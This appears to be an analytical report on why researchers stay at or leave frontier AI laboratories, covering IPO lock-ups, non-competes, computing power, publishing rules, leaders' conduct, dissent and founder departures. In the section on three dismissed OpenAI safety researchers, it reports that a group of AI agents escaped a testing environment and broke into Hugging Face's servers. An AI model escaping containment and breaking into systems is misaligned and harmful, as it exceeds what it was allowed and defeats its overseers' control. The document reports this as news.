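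Most Anthropic employees can't sell all their shares yet. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported in August that Anthropic was considering longer lock-ups than usual, the periods after a listing when existing shareholders may not sell. Directors, officers, and current and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Further batches, which include other investors' shares, become available on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, and the releases continue for about a year, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). 虎嗅网 reports that most ordinary employees also have to sell through prearranged plans, with a 60-day wait before the first sale. Financial advisers told journalists that many employees were confident in the company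 but still wanted cash soon, in case the price fell. The shares opened at $111.50 and fell below the $83 listing price within three trading days.

Lock-ups apply to former employees as well as current ones, so they don't keep people at a company, although reporters often describe them that way. Someone who resigns keeps their vested shares and waits for the same dates as everyone else to sell them. The financial reason to stay is unvested equity, which a listing doesn't release. After a listing, though, employees no longer have to pay to exercise options on shares that nobody can sell, and they can see what their shares are worth.

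Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the worry, on the day trading began, that the listing would lead employees to leave. The best evidence on this comes from the economist Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), which studied American companies that applied to list between 1985 and 2003. It compared about 1,500 that completed their listing with about 300 that withdrew. Comparing listed companies with private ones would be misleading, because companies choose when to list and may do so just after their best inventions.

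Companies may withdraw because something has gone wrong inside them, so he also needed a reason for withdrawing that had nothing to do with their research. He used the movement of the Nasdaq index in the two months after each company applied. Two similar companies might apply in the same year, one just before the market rises and the other just before it falls, and the second is more likely to withdraw. The method is valid only if a two-month swing in the market has no other lasting effect on what a company's inventors produce.

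Bernstein found that companies that went public filed about as many patents as they would have otherwise, but those patents received roughly 40% fewer citations in later patents, a common measure of importance. Inventors at these companies were about 18% more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less influential work. The companies replaced some of what they had lost by hiring new inventors and buying technology from outside.

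*Going Entrepreneurial?* (2017), by Tania Babina, Paige Ouimet and Rebecca Zarutskie, used American census employment records and found that going public led more employees to leave for start-ups, but not for established companies. The economists attribute this largely to wealth, which makes a risky job easier to accept.

If the pattern holds, Anthropic should expect to lose people mainly to new ventures and much less to Google or Meta. OpenAI would face the same risk if it went public. The effect may be harder to see at SpaceX, which mostly does other things and where xAI's researchers are a small part of the company.

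Bernstein found that the fall in research quality and the departures of inventors after a listing were smaller at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board. He takes this as a sign that managers who fear for their jobs turn to safer projects, which good inventors dislike. Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the general votes, and two of them are its chief executive and its chair, so shareholders can't easily push them toward such projects by threatening their jobs. That may help keep inventors who would leave because the work got duller, but it wouldn't stop those who leave because they can now afford to.

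Few of the companies Bernstein studied made their typical employee nearly as rich as Anthropic has, so wealth could have a much stronger effect at Anthropic. But researchers who believe the next few years of AI will be the most important may not want to spend them anywhere else. In early December it was far too soon to know, because the shares had been trading for barely two weeks.

### Notice periods and bans on joining a rival

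English courts enforce a non-compete clause only if it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect it. Employers in England can also use garden leave, a long notice period during which the employee is paid but stays at home and can't work for anyone else.

California has refused to enforce non-competes against employees since the 19th century, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024, its law has also declared them void regardless of where they were signed, although a court in London needn't follow that rule. A researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic in San Francisco can therefore quit and join a rival immediately, but former employers can still sue over trade secrets. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and that Apple has sued, accusing OpenAI of using internal Apple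 codenames to get confidential information from job candidates.

DeepMind's paid non-competes of six to twelve months therefore matter more in London than in California. AI research moves so quickly that someone who returns after a year away may find their best ideas out of date. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly in 2025 that DeepMind staff contacted him every week, in despair, to ask how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. He was recruiting for a competitor and had reason to make the clauses look bad, but DeepMind presumably wanted them to make hiring harder for rivals.

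It is unclear how much non-compete clauses reduce departures overall. Michigan banned them until 1985, when it lifted the ban, apparently by accident, while revising its competition law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming's *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009) compares the careers of Michigan inventors with those of inventors in other states that didn't enforce the clauses. After the ban ended, Michigan inventors' movement between employers fell by about 8% relative to those states, and by more among inventors with narrow specialities. This effect is modest, and it may not apply to AI researchers who, unlike Michigan's car engineers, are offered tens of millions of dollars to move.

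British contracts could still account for part of DeepMind's high two-year retention. Comparing DeepMind's staff in London and California would help test this, because they work for the same leaders under different law. If the London staff stayed much longer, their contracts would be a more likely explanation than their chief executive. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, which would have to account for London having fewer rival laboratories to join.

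The British government proposed in 2023 to limit non-competes to three months, and in late 2025 it consulted on further options, including a ban.

### Computing power as a reason to move

Researchers test ideas by training models, so the number of chips they can use limits how many ideas they can try. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a useful experiment needs 1,000 chips for a week and that one idea in 50 works. A team with 2,000 chips can run 104 experiments a year and expect about two successes, while a team with 8,000 can run 416 and expect about eight. A researcher can't make up for a shortage by working harder, and even a large salary wouldn't buy enough chips, since 8,000 cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

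Top researchers told Axios that they care deeply about computing power and about choosing their own technical approach. Zuckerberg said in a July 2025 interview that people he recruited for other parts of Meta used to ask how many staff they would manage, whereas AI researchers wanted the fewest people reporting to them and the most chips. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, said that a researcher he tried to hire from Meta told him to come back when he had 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

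These stories are plausible, but Zuckerberg was advertising one of the world's largest supplies of chips, and Srinivas was explaining why a smaller company struggles to recruit. No public study measures how computing power affects departures. Such a study would be difficult because laboratories don't disclose how many chips each team gets, and the laboratories with the most chips also tend to have the most money and the best-known models.

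A researcher's own share of computing power also matters more to them than the laboratory's total. A researcher at a giant company may wait months for chips that its product teams are using, while one at a start-up with a tenth as many chips may get most of them. The head of the laboratory usually decides how to divide the chips, sometimes within limits set by a parent company, as at Google DeepMind. When a researcher leaves because a rival offers more chips, the cause may be the laboratory's budget or its leader's decision about their project. A list of departures doesn't show which, and the researcher may not know either.

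### Freedom to publish

Universities reward scientists for publishing, and many researchers who move to a company want to keep doing it. Papers let researchers show their work to colleagues elsewhere, which is satisfying and useful when they next look for a job. But a laboratory that publishes a new training method gives it to every competitor.

DeepMind used to give its researchers generous freedom to publish. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the lab had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI. According to Nolan, the new process made it harder to publish work that revealed commercially valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in the company's products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the field.

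Former staff have linked the change to departures. One told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish is "a career killer" for a researcher. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, told Nolan that the number of people DeepMind hired for each one who left fell while the rules were tightening. A former engineer complained more broadly that people who joined before 2023 thought they were entering a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

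The timing doesn't prove much. Zeki's published ratios for DeepMind are from 2023 and 2026, too far apart to show whether the decline sped up after the rules changed. During those three years rivals also raised their pay, Google merged its two laboratories and DeepMind turned towards products. In the year to August 2026, 39% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which is puzzling at first if they wanted to publish, because both companies keep their own training methods secret.

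In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern examined whether scientists accept lower pay in return for the freedom to choose and publish their own research. Comparing salaries across scientists would be misleading, because the best scientists can get both more money and more freedom, which hides any pay they give up for that freedom. Stern therefore surveyed biologists finishing their postdoctoral posts and compared the job offers each person had received, which held ability constant.

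When Stern compared offers made to the same biologist, those that allowed more scientific freedom came with salaries roughly 25% lower. A biologist offered $80,000 for a job without publishing would typically be offered about $60,000 by an employer that allowed it. The relationship disappeared when he compared salaries across different people. His sample was small, and it covered young biologists in the 1990s, not AI researchers. In *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach asked a much larger group of doctoral students how much extra pay they would want for giving up publication. The answers ranged from hardly anything to a great deal.

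If DeepMind's researchers had been accepting lower pay in exchange for being able to publish, the new rules took away that benefit. A rival that paid better or had more chips would now be the better choice, even if it published no more than DeepMind did.

If the discount stays proportional to pay, Stern's estimate is also large enough to matter at frontier laboratories. The rival in the earlier example offers $10 million a year, and a quarter of that is $2.5 million. If the researcher's present laboratory lets her publish and the rival doesn't, that freedom would be reason enough to stay when she expects her shares to double, because staying then costs her $1.5 million a year. It wouldn't be enough if she expects the share price to stay flat. But the discount may not be proportional to total pay. If it applies only to a $0.5 million salary, it comes to $125,000, and nobody has measured how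 much pay senior AI researchers would give up to publish.

Stern's result suggests that research freedom may matter more after a laboratory lists on the stock market, though he didn't study listings. A researcher with $40 million in the bank can afford to give up a quarter of her pay, or all of it, to work on what she likes and publish the results. A listed laboratory may do more to keep her by letting her choose her next project than by giving her another retention grant.

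## How leaders' conduct affects the decision to stay

A researcher who can afford to leave is freer to act on her opinion of the lab's leaders. "Leadership style" is too vague to explain her decision, so it helps to look at conduct that outsiders can check, such as whether leaders keep their commitments, let researchers choose their own work, explain decisions, and listen to people who disagree rather than punish them.

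A leader's conduct leads to a resignation only through several steps. A researcher first has to draw a conclusion about the future, for example that a leader who broke one promise will break others. She may then feel less attached to the laboratory, think about leaving, look at other jobs and finally resign. She can stop at any step, perhaps because half her shares haven't vested or because no other laboratory seems better.

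### Surveys of leadership and quitting

Most research on this subject asks employees to rate their manager and say how likely they are to quit. A meta-analysis pools many such surveys and usually reports a correlation (from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation). The most studied style is "transformational" leadership, in which a manager sets out an inspiring purpose, encourages new ideas and pays attention to individuals. Across 141 samples and 47,485 people, its correlation with the intention to quit is about −0.35. *Dönüşümsel liderliğin işten ayrılma niyeti üzerindeki etkisi*, a Turkish meta-analysis of 19 studies, found nearly the same correlation (−0.339) and no significant difference between industries.

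The correlation of −0.35 between ratings of leaders and people's intention to quit means that the ratings account for roughly 12% of the variation in that intention (−0.35 squared is about 0.12). The relationship varies a lot between individual workplaces. *Job Satisfaction, Leadership Behaviors, and Turnover Intention Among Nurses in Saudi Arabia* found a correlation of −0.481, which corresponds to about 23% of the variation. *Testing turnover intentions and organizational justice on servant leadership*, a study in sub-Saharan Africa, found that "servant" leadership (putting subordinates' needs first) explained only 2%.

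Leaders' conduct may affect the decision to stay largely by changing how valued employees feel by the organisation. *The Effect of Work Engagement and Perceived Organizational Support on Turnover Intention* pooled 20 studies of 14,101 nurses and found a correlation of −0.32 between feeling valued and intending to quit, though results varied so much across studies that the average is only a rough guide.

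In these surveys, the same person usually rates the manager and says whether they want to leave, often on the same day. Someone who has already decided to leave may give the manager a lower rating, and a bad week can affect both answers. The correlations therefore can't show that managers caused anyone to want to leave.

Wanting to leave is also different from leaving. *Entrepreneurial Leadership and Turnover Intention of Employees* defends using intention as a substitute for quitting because the two go together. They do, but fairly loosely. In a widely cited meta-analysis from 2000, Rodger Griffeth, Peter Hom and Stefan Gaertner put the correlation at 0.38. If leadership affected quitting only through intention, its correlation with quitting would be

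−0.35 × 0.38 ≈ −0.13.

Even a correlation this small would matter to a laboratory. Suppose 10% of researchers leave in a year. If leaving counts as 1 and staying as 0, the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. If the relationship is causal, raising leadership quality by one standard deviation would cut attrition by 0.13 × 0.3 = 0.039, from 10% to about 6%. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers would keep 39 more each year.

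Few studies can directly test how leaders' conduct affects the decision to stay, partly because few people quit during any one study. *Work Demands, Burnout, and Withdrawal Behaviors Among Healthcare Workers* names the small number of actual departures as a main weakness of the research it reviewed.

In *People Management Skills, Employee Attrition, and Manager Rewards* (2021), the economists Mitchell Hoffman and Steven Tadelis combined a large high-technology company's records of who left with employees' ratings of their managers, on questions such as whether the manager was trustworthy and involved people in decisions. Fewer people left under better-rated managers. The pattern also held for new recruits and for employees who switched managers, so it is unlikely that the good managers just started with contented teams. This is the strongest evidence here that managers' conduct affects whether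 people actually quit, though it concerns the managers people work with every day, not the chief executive.

Research teams may also need a different kind of leader from other teams. Robert Keller (2006) followed 118 research and development teams at five companies. Transformational leadership predicted better technical quality a year later, especially in research projects. In development projects, defining people's tasks clearly was the stronger predictor. Keller measured the teams' results rather than turnover, and good studies of who leaves such teams are scarce.

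### Keeping commitments

A researcher relies on leaders' promises about money and computing power to plan her work, and she may have taken the job because of a promise about how the company would use its models. If the leaders break either kind of promise, she loses what they promised and has to discount everything else they have told her. This matters especially to safety researchers, because their work is useful only if leaders act on it later, when that may be expensive.

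In 2007 Hao Zhao and three colleagues pooled 51 studies of employees who thought their employer had broken its promises. These employees were more distrustful, less committed and more inclined to leave, but the researchers found no significant link between this belief and actual departures.

In July 2023 OpenAI put Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever in charge of a new team that would work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Leike resigned in May 2024. He said publicly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Fortune reported, from unnamed sources, that the team had never received its promised share and that leaders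 had repeatedly turned down its requests.

Sam Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. But OpenAI closed the team after Leike and Sutskever left, which makes it hard to believe that the rest of the computing power was coming, even though only ten months of the four years had passed. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks.

Sherwood News described a similar sequence at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to prevent harm, supports them for a while, then loses interest and cuts their funding. Some of them protest in public, and the company disbands the team in a reorganisation. This is a columnist's observation, not a count of cases, but what happened to OpenAI's safety team fits it closely.

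Anthropic also broke a commitment when it removed a pledge to halt the development of its models if it failed to control their risks (The Straits Times, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that it made little sense to bind Anthropic alone while competitors pressed ahead. That is a serious argument, but competitors were also pressing ahead when Anthropic made the pledge. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, the month it removed the pledge. In an open letter, he lamented how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not name a particular decision.

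The two cases differ in where a disappointed researcher could go. Leike could move to a company that many people in his field thought more careful than OpenAI. A safety researcher disappointed with Anthropic had no obvious move to a frontier laboratory with a stronger pledge, so she might stay even if she trusted Anthropic's leaders less. Whether researchers stay after a broken promise therefore depends partly on what rival laboratories promise.

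#### Google's promise about weapons

The head of a division may be unable to keep a promise. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they reportedly obtained an assurance that DeepMind's technology would not have military uses. In 2018, after staff protested over Project Maven, Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It withdrew that rule in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and a Google colleague, James Manyika, explained the change in an article. They wrote that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security.

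In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind staff, about 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter asking its leaders to end military contracts, *Time* reported. Google said it was complying with its principles, but one signatory complained months later that the leaders had given no meaningful response. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, resigned in June 2026 over Google's agreement to supply the Pentagon.

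Turner's resignation is unusually easy to trace to the leaders' decisions, because he objected to a specific policy and gave it as his reason for leaving. A different head of DeepMind probably could not have kept him, because Google signs the contracts and could overrule anyone it appointed to run the laboratory. Many of Turner's colleagues presumably accepted Hassabis's argument, or disliked the deal but did not think it was worth resigning over.

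### Giving autonomy and explaining decisions

A researcher often chooses a laboratory to pursue a certain idea. If its leaders move her to a product team, she loses her main reason to stay rather than join an employer that would let her work on that idea. She may accept the move if she thinks it is temporary, which depends on what the leaders tell her and whether she believes them.

The best evidence on autonomy comes from an experiment in the IT division of a large American company, reported by Phyllis Moen, Erin Kelly and colleagues in *Can a Flexibility/Support Initiative Reduce Turnover Intentions and Exits?* (2017). Randomly chosen teams got more control over when and where they worked, and their managers learned to support them better. Over almost three years, members of these teams were less likely to quit than members of the other teams. Because the teams were chosen at random, the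 difference is hard to attribute to anything other than the programme. But the programme combined freedom with more supportive managers, so it is unclear which mattered more. Choosing one's hours is also a much smaller freedom than choosing what to research.

Leaders who don't explain a decision leave their staff to guess the reason, and people who are already unhappy tend to guess the worst. A 1990 study by Jerald Greenberg compared factories where workers took a temporary 15% pay cut. An executive at one factory explained the reasons at length and expressed regret, while workers at another got a short announcement. Theft rose at both but much more at the second. This suggests that an explanation can change how people respond to the same decision. OpenAI's directors had a similar experience in 2023, when they dismissed Altman without giving an example of what he had done wrong.

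#### Anthropic's internal culture

Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he spent at least a third of his working time on Anthropic's culture. He speaks to the whole company about every two weeks, usually from a document of a few pages, and also writes to employees on Slack. He said he wanted a reputation for telling them the truth about what was going wrong.

One of these messages became public in July 2025, when *Wired* obtained a note in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. He admitted that the money would probably enrich dictators, said he wasn't thrilled about it, and argued that a business could hardly operate if no bad person could ever benefit from its success. Even employees who hated the decision learned what compromises he was willing to make. The leak also showed why other chief executives write more guardedly.

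SignalFire reported in 2025 that Anthropic's employees credited the company with encouraging intellectual debate and giving researchers autonomy. Nolan adds that Anthropic has encouraged autonomy partly to compete with the higher salaries and famous names of larger companies. This evidence is thin because it doesn't show whether researchers elsewhere would say the same of their own laboratories. Anthropic's shares were also rising quickly, which would have encouraged people to stay even if the culture had been much worse.

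Growth will make these habits harder to keep up. A chief executive can address 5,300 people as easily as 500, but he can argue with a much smaller share of them. Most employees will increasingly get their answers from managers who joined recently.

### Responding to dissent

If leaders respond to an employee's objection by changing course or giving her a reason she can respect, she has grounds to speak up next time. If they ignore her, speaking up looks like a waste of effort, and if they punish her, it looks dangerous. In either case, she and the colleagues who were watching can then leave or keep quiet.

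Daniel Spencer compared 111 American hospitals in 1986 and found that those with more ways for employees to raise complaints kept more of their staff, though well-run hospitals may have had both more of these channels and better retention. In *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?* (2013), Elizabeth McClean, Ethan Burris and James Detert found that restaurants in one chain whose staff spoke up more had fewer departures when managers were willing and able to make changes, but more departures when managers weren't. Inviting criticism without acting on it may therefore be worse for retention than never asking for it.

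#### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Vox, which revealed the terms, reported that people who refused could lose vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April, refused to sign and expected to give up shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

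Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision allowing it to do so, and that the provision embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents containing such terms and his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely. But a threat can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out, so never having taken back equity is only a partial defence.

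OpenAI released its former employees from the agreements within days. In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. It asked companies to stop using such agreements. Newsday reported that four of the signatories were current OpenAI employees who withheld their names. No current OpenAI employee signed openly. The four evidently still saw a risk in being identified, though they are a tiny sample.

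According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI responded that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and it pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee. Members of Congress wanted more detail. Senator Schatz's office published a letter noting that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation, and asking whether the company followed such practices itself. Warren and Trahan saw a gap between Altman's public comments about risk and reports of how his company acted.

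In July 2024 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements, like OpenAI's terms, had barred criticism, and that some had been unclear about whether people could say they had signed. He promised that Anthropic wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. An important difference is that OpenAI had threatened shares people had already earned, whereas severance is an additional payment.

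In January, OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy on raising concerns. It prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report problems to government agencies. It still bans current and former employees from revealing trade secrets. A California law that took effect the same month protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors. The law doesn't list independent safety groups as recipients of protected reports, and the company's next major dispute was about such groups.

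#### The dismissal of three safety researchers

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. That summer OpenAI had disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI asked to investigate the break-in, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

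OpenAI said that "a thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company denied the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details.

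The researchers answered in a public letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they had followed the company's norms as they stood at the time, and that OpenAI was writing its policies for the investigation while the work was under way. Each also described a particular dispute:

| Researcher | Conduct in dispute | The researcher's account |
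|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
| Wang | Access to an executive's email | The company gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | Sharing material with people outside the company | Senior leaders knew of his work with other laboratories, and he removed sensitive details first |

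They also denied giving a journalist information about how difficult OpenAI's latest models were to monitor. Korbak said the company had given him its reason only verbally.

OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research, were set to delete automatically (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). This helps OpenAI's case somewhat, because the setting would stop an employer from checking what someone had shared, and OpenAI has real secrets to protect. But plenty of people use it for ordinary privacy, and the researchers maintain that they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

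Without knowing what they shared, an outsider can't judge whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them. Twenty House Democrats put that question to Altman in a letter of 29 October. The lawmakers also wrote, citing the *New York Times*, that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face break-in. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If so, they were wrong to reject the warning.

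Three dismissals barely change the attrition rate of a company with about 4,500 employees, but their effect on the remaining staff could be larger. Korbak and colleagues say in their letter that former colleagues have become afraid to speak, and that conduct OpenAI treated as normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next. They are interested parties, and nobody has published a survey of the people who remained. The letter also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees, about 9% of the company, had signed a petition on slowing the pace of frontier development, which is some evidence that staff had felt able to speak before.

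OpenAI could reassure its staff by stating exactly what employees may discuss with outside safety groups, which would not require disclosing anything about the three. The researchers asked for such rules. Clear rules would also let the company dismiss someone for breaking them without seeming to punish dissent.

#### Two responses to the same fear at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In public posts, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself and "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed how much was at stake. At Anthropic, he wrote, people understood the stakes well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

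One researcher who quit Anthropic understood its leaders' reasoning but thought it was wrong, and he didn't want a private company to gamble with people's lives at all. He didn't accuse the leaders of hiding their reasoning, so better communication would probably not have kept him. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he also left the AI industry altogether, so a rival's offer doesn't explain his departure. His posts don't mention whether he had tried to change the company's course from inside.

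Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with him the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and wasn't clearly on track to have one. But he believed the company was "trying its best", and he stayed.

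Stanciuc attributes the difference to whether each man accepted the argument that a less careful company would take over if Anthropic stopped, but their jobs may matter as much. Coxon's work made models more capable, so if he thought progress was too fast, he would have seen his own work as adding to the danger. Hubinger's work is meant to reduce that danger, so the same fear gives him a reason to stay. A laboratory whose leaders talk frankly about catastrophe might therefore keep its safety researchers more easily than it keeps the people who build its models.

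*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that, days later, Amodei called for the industry to slow its progress and promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Altman made the same promise. Coxon wanted more. He had suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, but Anthropic continued to make its models more capable.

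Hubinger's remarks are good evidence that an Anthropic employee can say alarming things in public and keep his job, even weeks before the company filed its prospectus. But he defended the leaders' motives, and Amodei largely shared his view, so an employee who attacked a particular decision or called Amodei dishonest might be treated differently.

### Telling trust from silence

Very few people explain a resignation in public. Safety researchers are more likely to write an open letter than are engineers who leave over a bad manager, so public accounts probably make safety disputes seem more important than they are. A few cases also get far more attention than others, which adds to the distortion. By paddo's count, Coxon's posts had 169 million views within a week, 28 times as many as Leike's announcement.

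People who leave may also want to justify a move to a competitor, and confidentiality terms prevent some of them from speaking freely. People who stay usually hold shares that could lose value if the public thought their employer was reckless, so their praise deserves somewhat less weight. Hubinger's criticism deserves more, because he had a financial motive to keep it to himself.

Low turnover is hard to interpret because it can result from either silence or trust. For example, two laboratories might each have 1,000 researchers, lose 60 people in an ordinary year, and make a decision that 100 of their researchers strongly oppose.

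| | First laboratory | Second laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents who tell the leaders | 90 | 5 |
| Opponents who leave | 10 | 10 |
| Opponents who stay without saying anything | 5 | 85 |
| Attrition for the year | 7% | 7% |

These figures are invented, but the two laboratories would look the same in any career database. The second is in more danger because its leaders don't know that 85 of their researchers object, and many of them might leave together if a good alternative appeared, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do when Microsoft offered them jobs in 2023.

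Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories publish how many important decisions were challenged and how many changed as a result. They argue that the second number is the best indicator of who has control, because leaders can welcome dissent and never act on it. A laboratory could game the count by recording trivial objections. It would be harder to game a record of whether people who objected were still employed two years later and had been promoted as often as their colleagues.

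Outsiders can also look for signs of trust in leaders by watching what employees do once they have less to lose by leaving or criticising the company. Many Anthropic employees will be in that position after they become able to sell shares for the first time over the coming year. If the leaders have earned their trust, most of those who leave should still speak well of them, and many should stay even though they no longer need the money. A run of departures alone wouldn't prove a lack of trust, because newly rich employees also leave companies they like, but it would be much stronger evidence if complaints that nobody had heard before followed.

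## Founder-led laboratories that lost their founding teams

Three founder-led laboratories have lost co-founders quickly, and one of them has lost every co-founder except its chief executive. This is surprising if working for a founder makes senior people stay, because the effect should be strongest among the chief executive's co-founders. They chose that person as a partner, usually own far more of the company than later recruits do, and helped decide what it would build. Anthropic, by contrast, has kept all seven founders who share its special votes.

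Nobody officially awards the title of co-founder, so the counts depend partly on who is given it. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, leaves out Ben Mann. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) calls two people who were leaving Thinking Machines Lab co-founders, but describes a third, Sam Schoenholz, as a member of its "founding team". The only known exit from Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the one Ilya Sutskever announced in SSI's *Updates* (2025).

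The figure for xAI comes from Business Insider, which reported in late March 2026 that the last of Elon Musk's 11 co-founders had left. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) repeated the claim with the qualifier "reportedly", but by 7 May The Information had stated it as fact in a guide to SpaceX's executives.

| Laboratory | Founding date | Co-founders, including the head | Remaining in December 2026 | Source of the count |
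|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2015 | 11 | Probably 3: Altman, Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba | OpenAI's launch announcement and later press reports |
| Anthropic | January 2021 | 7 (8 with Mann) | 7 (8 with Mann) | Anthropic's prospectus |
| xAI | March 2023 | 12 | 1: Musk | Business Insider, via The Next Web; The Information |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | 3 | 2: Sutskever and Daniel Levy | SSI |
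| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | 6 | 2: Murati and John Schulman | Axios for the four exits; press reports for the original six |

The figure for Safe Superintelligence dates from July 2025 and the one for Thinking Machines from July 2026, so either is too high if someone has left since without an announcement. The reports that place Zaremba at OpenAI are also from 2025.

### xAI

Gizmodo's *Ahead of the SpaceX IPO, xAI Has Now Shed All 11* reports that Musk started xAI in March 2023 with 11 partners from companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Tesla. Four of the 11 had left by the time SpaceX bought the company on 2 February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. The other seven left over the next eight weeks, so the rate of departures rose from about one every nine months to nearly one a week.

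The first four co-founders to leave xAI had different reasons. Kyle Kosic, who oversaw infrastructure, moved to OpenAI in mid-2024, and Christian Szegedy left in February 2025 (Nolan, *X-odus*, 2026). Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start a venture-capital firm. He said he wanted to focus on AI that is "safe and beneficial to humanity", and Musk replied, "We wouldn't be here without you" (SiliconANGLE, *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk’s xAI, is leaving the company*, 2025). Greg Yang stepped down in January 2026 because he had Lyme disease. He thought he had caught it long before and that the symptoms became noticeable only after overwork at xAI weakened his immune system (Bloomberg, *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis*, 2026).

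A week after the merger, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced within a day of each other that they were leaving. Wu had led the reasoning team, and Ba had led research and safety. Ba thanked Musk and promised to stay close "as a friend of the team".

Musk seems to have forced out some of the co-founders who left later. Reuters' *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* story that he had pushed out more co-founders because xAI's coding products were weak, and had brought in "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla to audit the staff. Guodong Zhang, who ran the image-generation product, announced his departure on 12 March, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Musk wrote the same day that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. The last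 two co-founders to leave were Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining, and Ross Nordeen, whom Business Insider called Musk's "right-hand operator".

It isn't clear how many of the seven resigned and how many Musk dismissed. The difference matters because a founder whom nobody can outvote can remove his co-founders, so founder control may protect the chief executive's job while making everyone else's less secure.

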